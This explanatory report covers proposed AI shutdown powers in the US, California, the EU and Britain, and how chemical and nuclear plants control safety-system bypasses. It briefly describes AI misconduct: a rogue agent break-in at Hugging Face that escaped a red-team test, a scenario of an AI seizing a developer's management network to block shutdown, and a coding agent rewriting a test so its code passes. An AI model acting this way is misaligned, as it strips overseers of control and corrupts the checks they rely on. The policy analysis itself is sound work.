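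The U.S. House of Representatives bill applies to a company that operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offers that technology to third parties, for example through a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

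Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as reducing a model's computing power or moving its users to an earlier version.

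An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them has a veto.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies "as soon as practicable". It must also preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order.
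4. The Secretary verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or operating data, and reports to Congress on the incident and the order.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails.
6. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days.

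Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill gives the Department of Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers, so the developer would have to carry out a shutdown order itself. If the AI system had taken control of the developer's scheduler or management network, the developer might be unable to obey.

The bill does not specify when an order ends or what a company must do to have it lifted. Because the weights have to be preserved, a company could restart a model quickly, so the conditions for restarting matter as much as the order.

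Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company with just $500 million a year in revenue from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, so either fine would be severe. But a company that earns more than

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

a year from its models takes in more each day than the largest fine. It might find it cheaper to pay than to switch off all its models, at least for a while. The fines are a better deterrent in the case of a training run. Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle at $3 an hour each costs $7.2 million a day, much less than $20 million. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

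The bill also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to test their switches and admit faults. But read literally, the provision could also cover a switch that failed in a real emergency, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did on 20 September, if the company repaired it within that time. The bill also doesn't require companies to test their switches regularly.

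### Hard cases

No court or agency has interpreted the bill, and what follows are readings of the July draft.

The bill may not cover a training run for a model that a laboratory intends only for its own staff. It covers a company that offers "such technology" to third parties and earns revenue from it. Read strictly, this means the company has duties only for the system it offers, so the run would be outside the bill. On a broader reading, a company that sells one large model has duties for all its large models, because the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing. The strict reading fits the wording better, but the broad one is arguable.

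Even on the broad reading, a new run might not count from the start. At $300,000 an hour for the same 100,000 accelerators, the run would pass $100 million only after

100,000,000 / 300,000 ≈ 333 hours,

or about 14 days. The required capabilities also mostly concern finished models. Of the four, only the ability to "shut down such technology" could plausibly mean halting a training run. The Secretary has to update the definitions every year and might extend them to internal models, though companies would probably challenge a rule that dropped a condition Congress had written into the law.

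The bill may also not cover an incident that begins in a test, because a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted much of the support for the bill, began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill would not have applied.

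The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could reasonably reply that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached another company's servers. On that reading, the exemption covers the test but not the break-in. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", which might also cover a badly controlled test. Congress could settle the matter by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

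The June case may fall outside the bill too. Anthropic met the conditions on sales, but a partner's demonstration of a jailbreak is probably not a covered incident. Nobody had shown that the model had killed people, caused $100 million of damage, hidden from a monitor or escaped its operators' control. The emergency power also requires that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning would not be enough. The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both the June and July cases, but read strictly, it might not have allowed Homeland Security to issue an order in either.

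For models already in use, the trigger may be too easy to meet. A "loss-of-control scenario" counts as a covered incident, and the definition includes any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, however little harm it causes. A coding agent that quietly rewrote a test to make its own program pass might qualify. The proportionality requirement would limit what the Secretary could order in response, but the company would still have to report the incident within 15 days.

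The bill's first kind of covered incident, sabotage of or interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, does not specify whether a person or an AI system must be the one interfering. Two of the other definitions explicitly refer to conduct or concealment by the technology. A court could infer that the drafters left the first definition open on purpose, so that it would cover an engineer who disabled a shutdown command. It could also decide that a bill about AI systems going out of control was not meant to cover disobedient staff.

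If people do count, it matters whose instruction is "lawful". Suppose an engineer on duty stops a run, and a manager with authority over the run decides the alarm was false and restarts it. If only a government order is a lawful instruction, the restart is an ordinary decision within the company. If the engineer's command counts too, the manager may have caused a reportable incident. The bill has no category for a permitted bypass, so it could treat a careful decision to continue the same way as sabotage. The company would pay any fine, because the manager is not a covered entity.

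### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could mean more delay. The Senate can still take up the bill by other procedures, according to Sabah's *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısı talebi reddedildi*.

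The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would address training more directly. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could use this power before any harm occurred. Because it covers development, it would apply whether or not the model was on sale. A company that refused to comply could face civil and criminal penalties.

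*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had established rules for reviewing models. The pause would legally halt training runs, including those in which nobody had found a fault.

The Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, is still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He will then join the House Democratic leadership. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate, and report that the form of any AI legislation is still unclear. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, and President Trump has called it a "hoax" that AI will take over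 and destroy the world.

### California's proposed emergency power

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not require any company to install a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

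The order asked the experts to consider having an independent organisation verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Ongoing checks would fill a gap in the federal bill, whose audit happens only after the government has ordered a stop and the company has confirmed it. Without them, a company might discover during an emergency that its switch no longer works.

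The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and that developers would have to demonstrate they could shut their models down.

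The proposed trigger is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate every order and update its safety guidance. On paper this is a better design than the federal one, because it allows action before the harm happens, requires officials to end the order, and includes a review of whether the order was right.

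The independent checks may be harder to achieve. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face incident, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep getting work. That pressure might make an auditor hesitate to demand a test that would stop an expensive training run. The experts suggest licensing auditors and considering whether state officials, instead of the companies, should assign the work.

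None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the decision to sign them would probably fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. The federal FRONTIER Act could also be an obstacle. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those areas don't include emergency shutdowns, but they cover many of the checks that would support them. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection, although no revised text had appeared by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

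### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These people usually work for the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer, so the article does little to help anyone halt a training run. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, for some uses until December 2027.

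The Commission has a stronger power under Article 93, which lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. A withdrawal affects only the European market, though, so the company would keep the weights and could continue to run the model for customers in other countries.

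Britain has proposed a more general power over computer systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended cyber-security regulation to data centres and let ministers direct regulated organisations to act against threats to national security. Such a direction might conceivably require a data centre to disconnect equipment. But the government wrote the bill to deal with cyber-attacks, and using it to stop a training run could be as awkward as using an export law.

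| Measure | Who orders the stop | When | Could it halt training? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Doubtful if the model is not on sale | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When the company decides | Depends on the company | Blocked from fast passage |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Introduced, changes proposed |
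| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Probably | Awaiting a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | To enforce the rules or reduce a serious risk | Not directly | Powers in effect |

### Who should hold the switch

The best argument for giving a government the power to order a shutdown is that a company may have good commercial reasons not to stop, since others would bear much of the harm. A switch that only the company can use, as in Kennedy's bill, helps when the company wants to stop and can't, but it doesn't give the company any more reason to stop.

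Supporters also argue that control makes the technology easier to sell. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in support of the Kill Switch Act that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this does not settle whether the government should be able to use it.

Letting either a laboratory or a government stop a training run on its own would catch more dangerous runs than relying on just one of them, but it would also stop more harmless runs. Suppose the laboratory would fail to stop 30% of dangerous runs and the government 60%, and their mistakes are independent. If either can order a stop, only 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of dangerous runs would continue. Suppose also that the laboratory would wrongly stop 5% of harmless runs and the government 2%. Together they would stop 1 − (0.95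 × 0.98) = 6.9% of harmless runs. Requiring both to agree would reduce that to 0.1%, but 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 72% of dangerous runs would continue.

These figures are invented, and assuming independence makes a government switch look more useful than it would be, because officials would learn of most incidents from the company. The federal bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, while the break-in at Hugging Face spread within hours. California's experts would shorten the deadline for critical incidents to 48 hours, which is still too slow for a case like that. A government switch is therefore more useful when a company knows of a danger and refuses to act than when it has not noticed the danger.

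In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a research organisation in Washington, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to solve such problems immediately. Thierer thinks the government is more likely to misuse the power or create new problems. Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. That risk is a stronger reason to write demanding rules and test compliance than to have no rules, because nothing in the bill prevents a company from doing more than the minimum.

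Political misuse is harder to rule out. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. An official could order a stop to punish a company that had fallen out with the White House, or refuse to order one for a favoured company. The bill's protections against a punitive order mostly apply after it has been issued. The Secretary who issued the order also decides the petition against it, and waiting five days for an answer would cost the example cluster $36 million (120 hours at $300,000 an hour). Court review and the report to Congress might discourage an official from acting in bad faith, but they don't help outsiders who think the government should have ordered a stop and did not.

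Disruption of services is a serious objection to shutting down a model that is already in use. The June order cut off everyone who relied on Fable, even though the government's stated concern was foreign access. Anthropic's older models reduced the disruption, and the Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider moving customers to an earlier version. The bill addresses widely used models more clearly than training runs, where a mistaken order would do the public the least harm.

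Making companies pay for more of the harm would not require a government switch. The same week California published its recommendations, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyber-attacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. If such suits succeed, laboratories will have more reason to stop a dangerous run themselves. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

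## How other industries permit a safety system to be bypassed

The AI Kill Switch Act has no rules for permitted bypasses, but chemical plants and nuclear power stations have had them for decades. Their rules let people deliberately switch off part of a safety system if they limit how long it stays off and protect the plant by other means during that time.

### Why plants need bypasses

A chemical plant's automatic shutdown system, which engineers call a safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, a computer that evaluates their signals, and equipment, such as valves, that brings the process to a safe state. *A bypass by any name is risky*, Elliott's paper for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, lists the usual reasons for bypassing part of such a system: start-up, a change from one stage of the process to the next, maintenance, testing, and the repair or replacement of faulty instruments.

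Without a bypass, a technician who tested a pressure sensor by feeding it a false high reading would shut down the plant every time. Not testing would be worse, because a failed sensor could go unnoticed until the plant needed it. Start-up can also require a bypass. A trip that stops a pump when the flow is too low would otherwise prevent the pump from ever starting, since there is no flow until it runs.

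Occasionally an interlock blocks the safe action. For example, an interlock that holds a drain valve shut to prevent spills becomes dangerous if operators have to empty the tank because of a fire.

Plants also refer to bypasses as inhibits, suppressions, forcing, impairments or bridging. A company that controls only the switches labelled "bypass" could therefore miss some of the ways its staff bypass protection.

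### A bypass in a chemical plant

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, which include chemicals and oil refining. Suppose that a pressure sensor on a reaction vessel has begun to give erratic readings, and replacing it will take four hours. In a well-run plant, the bypass goes through eight steps:

1. The technician requests the bypass, naming the sensor, the reason and the time needed. This guards against bypassing the wrong device, which Elliott lists as a known problem with manual switches.
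2. An engineer assesses what could go wrong while the sensor is out of action and what other protection remains. This guards against the assumption that a short bypass must be harmless.
3. Somebody other than the technician approves the request. A person under pressure to finish a job is a poor judge of whether the job should wait.
4. The plant puts a compensating measure in place. For example, an operator might watch a second pressure gauge with orders to shut down at a set reading. This replaces some of the lost protection.
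5. The approval sets a time limit, so that a temporary bypass does not quietly become permanent.
6. A display in the control room shows the bypass. Otherwise an operator might hold back in an emergency, expecting a trip that will never come.
7. A log records who applied the bypass, when and why. The next shift then knows about it, and managers can see whether the same sensor needs bypassing every month.
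8. The technician checks that the new sensor works and removes the bypass, and the operator confirms that the display has cleared. This guards against a forgotten bypass and against a repair that did not work.

The standard supports most of these steps, some more strongly than others. It permits continued operation only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know the maximum time allowed, and what to do before they remove the bypass. Key locks, passwords or similar means must prevent unauthorised use. The standard also requires the operator's display to show critical information about the state of the safety system, and gives a bypass as an example. It only suggests, in a note, an automatic time limit or a cap on simultaneous bypasses.

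The clauses that Elliott quotes don't require a separate approver or a log. Plants add these through their own procedures, with help from trade guides. One such guide, Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override*, covers who requests, checks and approves a bypass and what to record. An auditor who checked only against those clauses might therefore accept a plant where technicians approve their own bypasses.

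The time limit matters because the risk grows with every hour. If the pressure in the vessel rises dangerously once every ten years on average, the chance that it does so during a four-hour bypass is

4 / (10 × 8,760) ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 22,000. An operator at the second gauge who would catch nine in ten such events reduces the chance of an accident to about one in 220,000. If everybody forgets the bypass for a year and the operator goes back to other work, the chance is nearly one in ten.

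Marszal says in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, "You cannot leave a device in bypass forever." A sensible maximum is the repair time that engineers assumed when calculating the system's reliability, because a longer bypass makes that calculation wrong. Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, gives a limit of 14 days for instruments whose protective function is part of the ordinary control system. In the example, a 14-day bypass with no compensating measure would mean about a one in 260 chance of an accident, which might be tolerable for a small leak but hardly for an explosion.

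### Voting between redundant channels

Plants can keep some automatic protection during a bypass by measuring the same thing with several independent sensors. Each sensor, with its wiring and electronics, forms a channel, and the system trips, shutting down the plant, when enough channels send a trip signal. A two-out-of-three system needs signals from any two channels, so one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

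Suppose that each channel has a probability *p* of missing a real danger, independently of the others. The system misses the danger if exactly two channels miss it or all three do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 1%, this comes to 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or about 0.03%. The same formula gives the chance of a spurious trip if each channel also has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm over some period.

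When a technician bypasses one channel in a system that needs two of three channels to vote for a shutdown, the system still counts the bypassed channel as either "trip" or "no trip". If it counts as "no trip", both remaining channels must vote to trip before the plant shuts down. If it counts as "trip", either remaining channel can shut down the plant alone.

| State of the system | What causes a trip | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a spurious trip |
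|---|---|---|---|
| All three channels working | Any two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| One bypassed, counted as "no trip" | Both of the others | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| One bypassed, counted as "trip" | Either of the others | 0.01% | 1.99% |

Counting the channel as "no trip" makes the system about 67 times as likely to miss a real danger, and less reliable than a single sensor. Counting it as "trip" makes the system safer than before but 67 times as likely to stop unnecessarily. A plant manager who dislikes interruptions will be tempted to choose "no trip", which will make the plant seem to run more smoothly.

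A brief bypass of this kind only slightly raises the average chance of missing a danger over the year. That average doubles when a channel is counted as "no trip" for about 1.5% of the year, or 133 hours. A plant that tests each channel for an hour a month uses 36 of those hours.

All these figures apply only if the channels fail independently. Three sensors from the same factory, or three copies of the same program, may share a fault, and voting does not protect against a fault that affects all three at once.

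### Testing and repair in nuclear plants

Many reactors have a fourth channel, which makes the choice easier. Bypassing one channel of a two-out-of-four system turns it into a two-out-of-three system, under guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote for its own reviewers. With the same 1% figures, the chance of missing a real danger rises from about 0.0004% to 0.03%. The relative increase is large, but the plant is still as well protected during the test as a three-channel plant with no channel bypassed.

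The guidance explains how to apply IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems in nuclear power stations. If a computer-based system detects that an instrument has failed, it should automatically put the instrument's channel into the "trip" state unless an operator has already bypassed it. A fault that nobody deals with therefore brings the plant closer to a shutdown, and only a deliberate act can move it further from one.

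American nuclear plants don't all follow the same edition of the standard. According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), applications since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition, while many older plants may follow an earlier standard, IEEE 279, or the terms of their original licences. In December 2025, the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which adds an explicit requirement to address failures that disable several channels through a common cause.

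The NRC also limits how long a channel can stay out of service. According to the NRC's *Issue 112*, the owners of Westinghouse reactors asked for longer limits in 1983. They wanted to leave a failed channel untripped for six hours instead of one, and to bypass a channel for four hours instead of two during tests. They also wanted to test the channels every three months instead of monthly, with the channel under test in bypass instead of in "trip".

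The owners' argument was partly about safety. A reactor that trips for no reason puts sudden demands on its cooling equipment, and this carries a small risk of its own. They estimated these changes in the frequency of core melts:

| Cause of the core melt | Change per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| The reactor fails to shut down when it should | +5 in 100 million |
| The reactor shuts down unnecessarily | −7 in 100 million |
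| Total | −2 in 100 million |

The estimates came from companies that expected to save money. The NRC concluded that the risk would stay essentially the same rather than fall, and that less testing would save the industry about $160 million over the life of 61 reactors. In 1985 it accepted the owners' report with limitations. These are not today's limits at any particular plant, but they show that a regulator used numbers to weigh false trips against missed ones, and counted the danger of a false trip as well as its cost.

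### Bypasses that announce and remove themselves

Operators can take a bypass into account only if they know about it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC adopted a requirement, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(v), for automatic indication of whether safety systems are bypassed or able to work. Automatic indication is important because a technician who forgets to remove a bypass may also forget to report it.

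Regulatory Guide 1.47 describes an acceptable way to meet this requirement and several related ones. It endorses the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 as part of the method, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, which found no problems with the guide in 2015. Regulatory guides are not binding, so a plant could use another method if it convinced the NRC that the method met the regulation.

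Some bypasses must also end automatically. An operating bypass suspends a trip that is unnecessary in one phase of operation, such as a low-pressure trip while a cold reactor is starting up. IEEE 603 requires the system to remove this bypass once conditions change, and the NRC's guidance interprets this to mean that "the reactor operator shall have no role in such removal". The operator may apply the bypass but cannot prolong it, whether by forgetting about it or by choice.

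People can also override a safety system by stopping it too soon. The guidance therefore calls for "seal-in" features, which ensure that a protective action, once started, runs to completion. When power returns after a cut, the equipment should stay in its safe state until an operator changes it under the plant's procedures. Operators must still be able to start the protective action by hand if the computers fail.

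While a reactor is running, technicians may not use a test procedure that requires them to disconnect wires or install jumpers, the short wires that bridge a gap in a circuit. Unlike a proper bypass switch, a jumper doesn't light a lamp in the control room, and it is easy to leave in place by accident.

### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Written procedures cannot foresee every emergency. American reactors have a rule for the case in which obeying the licence would endanger the public, and its text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Paragraph (x) of 10 CFR 50.54 lets a plant depart from a licence condition or a technical specification (a detailed operating limit in the licence) if all of these are true:

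- There is an emergency.
- The action is reasonable.
- The plant needs it immediately to protect public health and safety.
- No permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

The last condition allows for the limits on what people can do under pressure. The operators have to prove only that no lawful alternative was obvious at the time, not that none existed. A later investigation might find one without showing that they broke the rule.

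Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the action beforehand. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that a more senior person may also approve it. At a permanently closed plant, a certified fuel handler may do so too. Nobody has to contact the company's head office or the regulator first. A senior operator is close enough to act in time and has passed a licensing process that tests knowledge of the plant.

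The rule does not let a plant stay open to avoid losing money. A different procedure applies when a plant is temporarily out of compliance and would have to shut down with no benefit to safety. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that the regulator can choose not to enforce the condition in such cases. The regulator, not the company, decides when there is time to ask and the company has a financial interest in the answer.

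Another exception, in paragraph (dd), lets a plant depart from its licence for national security rather than for the safety of the plant. Congress or the President must have established a national security emergency, and the national command authority must need the departure. The approval rule in paragraph (y) refers only to paragraph (x), so the text does not require a senior operator to approve a departure under (dd).

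eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer set of rules for commercial reactors, repeats the emergency exception almost word for word. At some plants it lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" give the approval. The older rules may soon change, because the NRC proposed a broad rewrite in July 2026. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, its chairman hoped that the commission would review a final version around the end of the year.

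### Keys, passwords, seals and slow movement

A bypass procedure works better if the equipment makes it hard to ignore, traditionally with a key switch. The NRC once considered requiring two key switches on every channel of a reactor's trip system, one for bypassing the channel and one for use during shutdown. A key limits access to whoever holds it, and the switch works when the computers are down. But Elliott complains that in practice anybody can turn a switch, and that switches keep no record of who did.

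Elliott's employer sells software that replaces them, so the comparison is not neutral. But software can record every bypass and show the list to the next shift. It can also block the removal of a bypass while the sensor is still signaling a trip, because removing it then would shut down the plant by accident.

Passwords are easy to share, and an intruder might use one remotely. Elliott concedes that software bypasses need strong protection against hackers. If the bypass controls run on the plant's ordinary control system, a failure of that system can hide both the state of the process and the bypasses in force. TÜV, a certification body, strongly recommends separating the tools that apply bypasses from those that program the safety system. Otherwise, somebody with permission to suspend one sensor for an hour might be able to change the conditions that trigger a shutdown.

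A seal shows that an override has happened but doesn't prevent it. A numbered plastic tag on a valve or switch cover breaks when somebody opens the valve or cover, so an inspector can see later that it was opened. Seals therefore suit controls that people must be able to reach instantly in an emergency, where a lock could be fatal. They are useful only if somebody checks them and asks about the broken ones.

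A two-person rule prevents one person from acting alone, whether by mistake or on purpose. Suppose a technician wrongly judges a bypass to be safe once in 20 requests, and a colleague who checks independently catches 80% of these errors. Then one request in 100 leads to an unsafe bypass. If the colleague signs without checking, the rate is still one in 20, and the technician may be less careful because someone else also signs. Nuclear plants use a weaker version of the rule. The NRC accepts a procedure that limits bypass controls to qualified staff, who need the control room operator's permission for access. Plants often add locks and alarms to the panel doors.

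Machine makers limit the danger during a bypass as well as access to it. In practice, the European rules for working with a guard open usually mean that the machine moves slowly and stops when the operator lets go of a control. If a robot arm moves at 2 metres a second and the technician takes half a second to let go, the arm travels a metre before it begins to stop. At 25 centimetres a second, it travels 12.5 centimetres, which gives a person a reasonable chance of stepping clear. This mode allows the work that required the bypass but not normal production, so there is little to gain from leaving it on.

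### What the procedures have in common

The procedures in these industries share most of the following elements, though the emergency rule for reactors omits several because there may be no time for them:

- a specific reason, and a bypass that covers only the device or function concerned
- an assessment of the danger before the bypass begins
- approval by a named and qualified person, preferably not the one who asked
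- a compensating measure, such as a working spare channel, an operator on watch or slower movement
- a time limit, or a condition that ends the bypass automatically
- an indication that everyone who relies on the protection can see, and that does not depend on anybody's memory
- a record of who did what, when and why
- a manual stop that still works during the bypass
- a check that the protection works again before normal operation resumes
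- a separate, narrow rule for emergencies, which states in advance who may approve a departure and for what purpose

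## How often safety stops are overridden, and why

Factory workers often disable safeguards without following a bypass procedure. Between 2020 and 2022, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, at least for some tasks. Studies of factories and hospitals point to similar causes: the safeguard obstructs necessary work, the machine has no safe mode for doing that work, managers tolerate the practice, or too many alarms are false.

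### The German survey

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports the results of the questionnaire, which had 16 questions and took less than five minutes. Respondents were self-selected, as DGUV promoted the questionnaire at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media. Just under 70% were occupational safety professionals, and 71% had more than ten years' experience.

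Respondents estimated that people defeated safeguards temporarily on 17.2% of machines, restoring them after a particular task, and permanently on 10%. Permanent defeats are especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know about them. The estimates varied widely between groups:

| Respondents' companies | Machines with defeated safeguards |
|---|---|
| All | 27.2% |
| Wood and metal working | 39.6% |
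| Energy, textiles, electrical goods and media | 23.6% |
| Raw materials and chemicals | 22.4% |
| Fewer than 50 employees | 37.1% |
| 250 employees or more | 23.1% |
| Superiors tolerated defeats | 33.0% |
| Superiors did not tolerate defeats | 22.9% |

The estimates are respondents' opinions and were not checked by inspecting machines. People who worry about defeated safeguards may be more willing to answer a survey about them, which would raise the estimates. Workers may also hide some cases from safety staff, which would lower them. More than half of the respondents worked in or for large companies, where the estimates were lower, so a sample with more small firms would probably have produced a higher average.

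DGUV also did not ask whether anyone had approved the change under a written procedure, so some of the temporary cases may have been permitted bypasses. A few respondents said they would accept disabling a safeguard if a risk assessment had identified other protective measures, which is close to what the chemical industry's rules require.

### Why the figures do not prove a decline

An earlier German study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), found a higher figure. Its 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, collected in 2004, gave an average estimate of nearly 37%. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% permanent and 23% temporary bypassing.

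The 2004 questionnaire, which DGUV reproduces, asked what percentage of *protective devices* people had defeated, while the later survey asked about *machines*. If a workshop has ten machines with four guards each, and workers disable one guard on each of five machines, they have defeated 12.5% of the guards but affected 50% of the machines. In its press release about the earlier study, DGUV itself confused the two measures by applying the 37% to machines.

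The later survey also covered many more industries. In wood and metal working, its closest match to the 2004 sample, the estimate was 39.6%, slightly above the old figure. That does not prove an increase either, because the units still differ. The 2004 estimates also varied by role, with the companies' own safety specialists putting the share at just under a third, significantly lower than the respondents as a whole.

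In the later survey, 57.3% of respondents thought defeats had become less common over the past decade, and 18.5% thought they had become more common. The majority may be right, but many of them had spent those years trying to prevent defeats, which may have biased them toward thinking they had succeeded.

### What managers know

About half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard, and only 16.9% could rule it out. Where superiors tolerated this, respondents estimated that safeguards were permanently out of action on 10.9% of machines, compared with 5.7% elsewhere. DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence.

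That is plausible, but the survey shows only a correlation between two estimates, both supplied by the same person. A respondent with a low opinion of a company might give gloomy answers to both questions. Company size may also explain part of the link. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, 59.1% of respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware, compared with 45% in large companies, and respondents in the small firms also gave higher estimates of defeated machines.

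Causation could also run the other way, because managers have more chances to notice a defeated machine in a company that has more of them. If a manager has a 10% chance of noticing each defeated machine, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.9³ = 27% in a company with three and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% in a company with ten. The second company would look more tolerant even if its managers had no effect on how the staff behaved.

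The earlier German study has more direct evidence that companies tolerate the defeat of safeguards. During routine visits, inspectors and company staff documented 202 cases. According to the full DGUV report, the company tolerated the practice in almost 60% of them. In 14%, somebody expected operators to defeat the safeguard, but the pressure often came from colleagues, and the report concludes that the company itself expected it in only about 7%. The visits covered only machines with a defeated safeguard, so they show that tolerance is common in such cases but not how much it contributes to them.

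Managers sometimes know which employees override safety devices. *Bypassed interlock leads to prosecution* (2015), an article in the trade magazine *Controls, Drives & Automation*, reports that a British maker of paper products knew its engineers used special keys to override guards when diagnosing faults. At least three members of the maintenance team had these keys. Like a formal bypass, such unspoken permission saves time, but it comes without a risk assessment, a compensating measure or a time limit.

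Manufacturers can also set a bad example. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards while working at the respondents' companies. In 19 of the 202 earlier cases, the manufacturer's installation or maintenance staff had shown the customer how to defeat the safeguard.

### Work that the safeguard prevents

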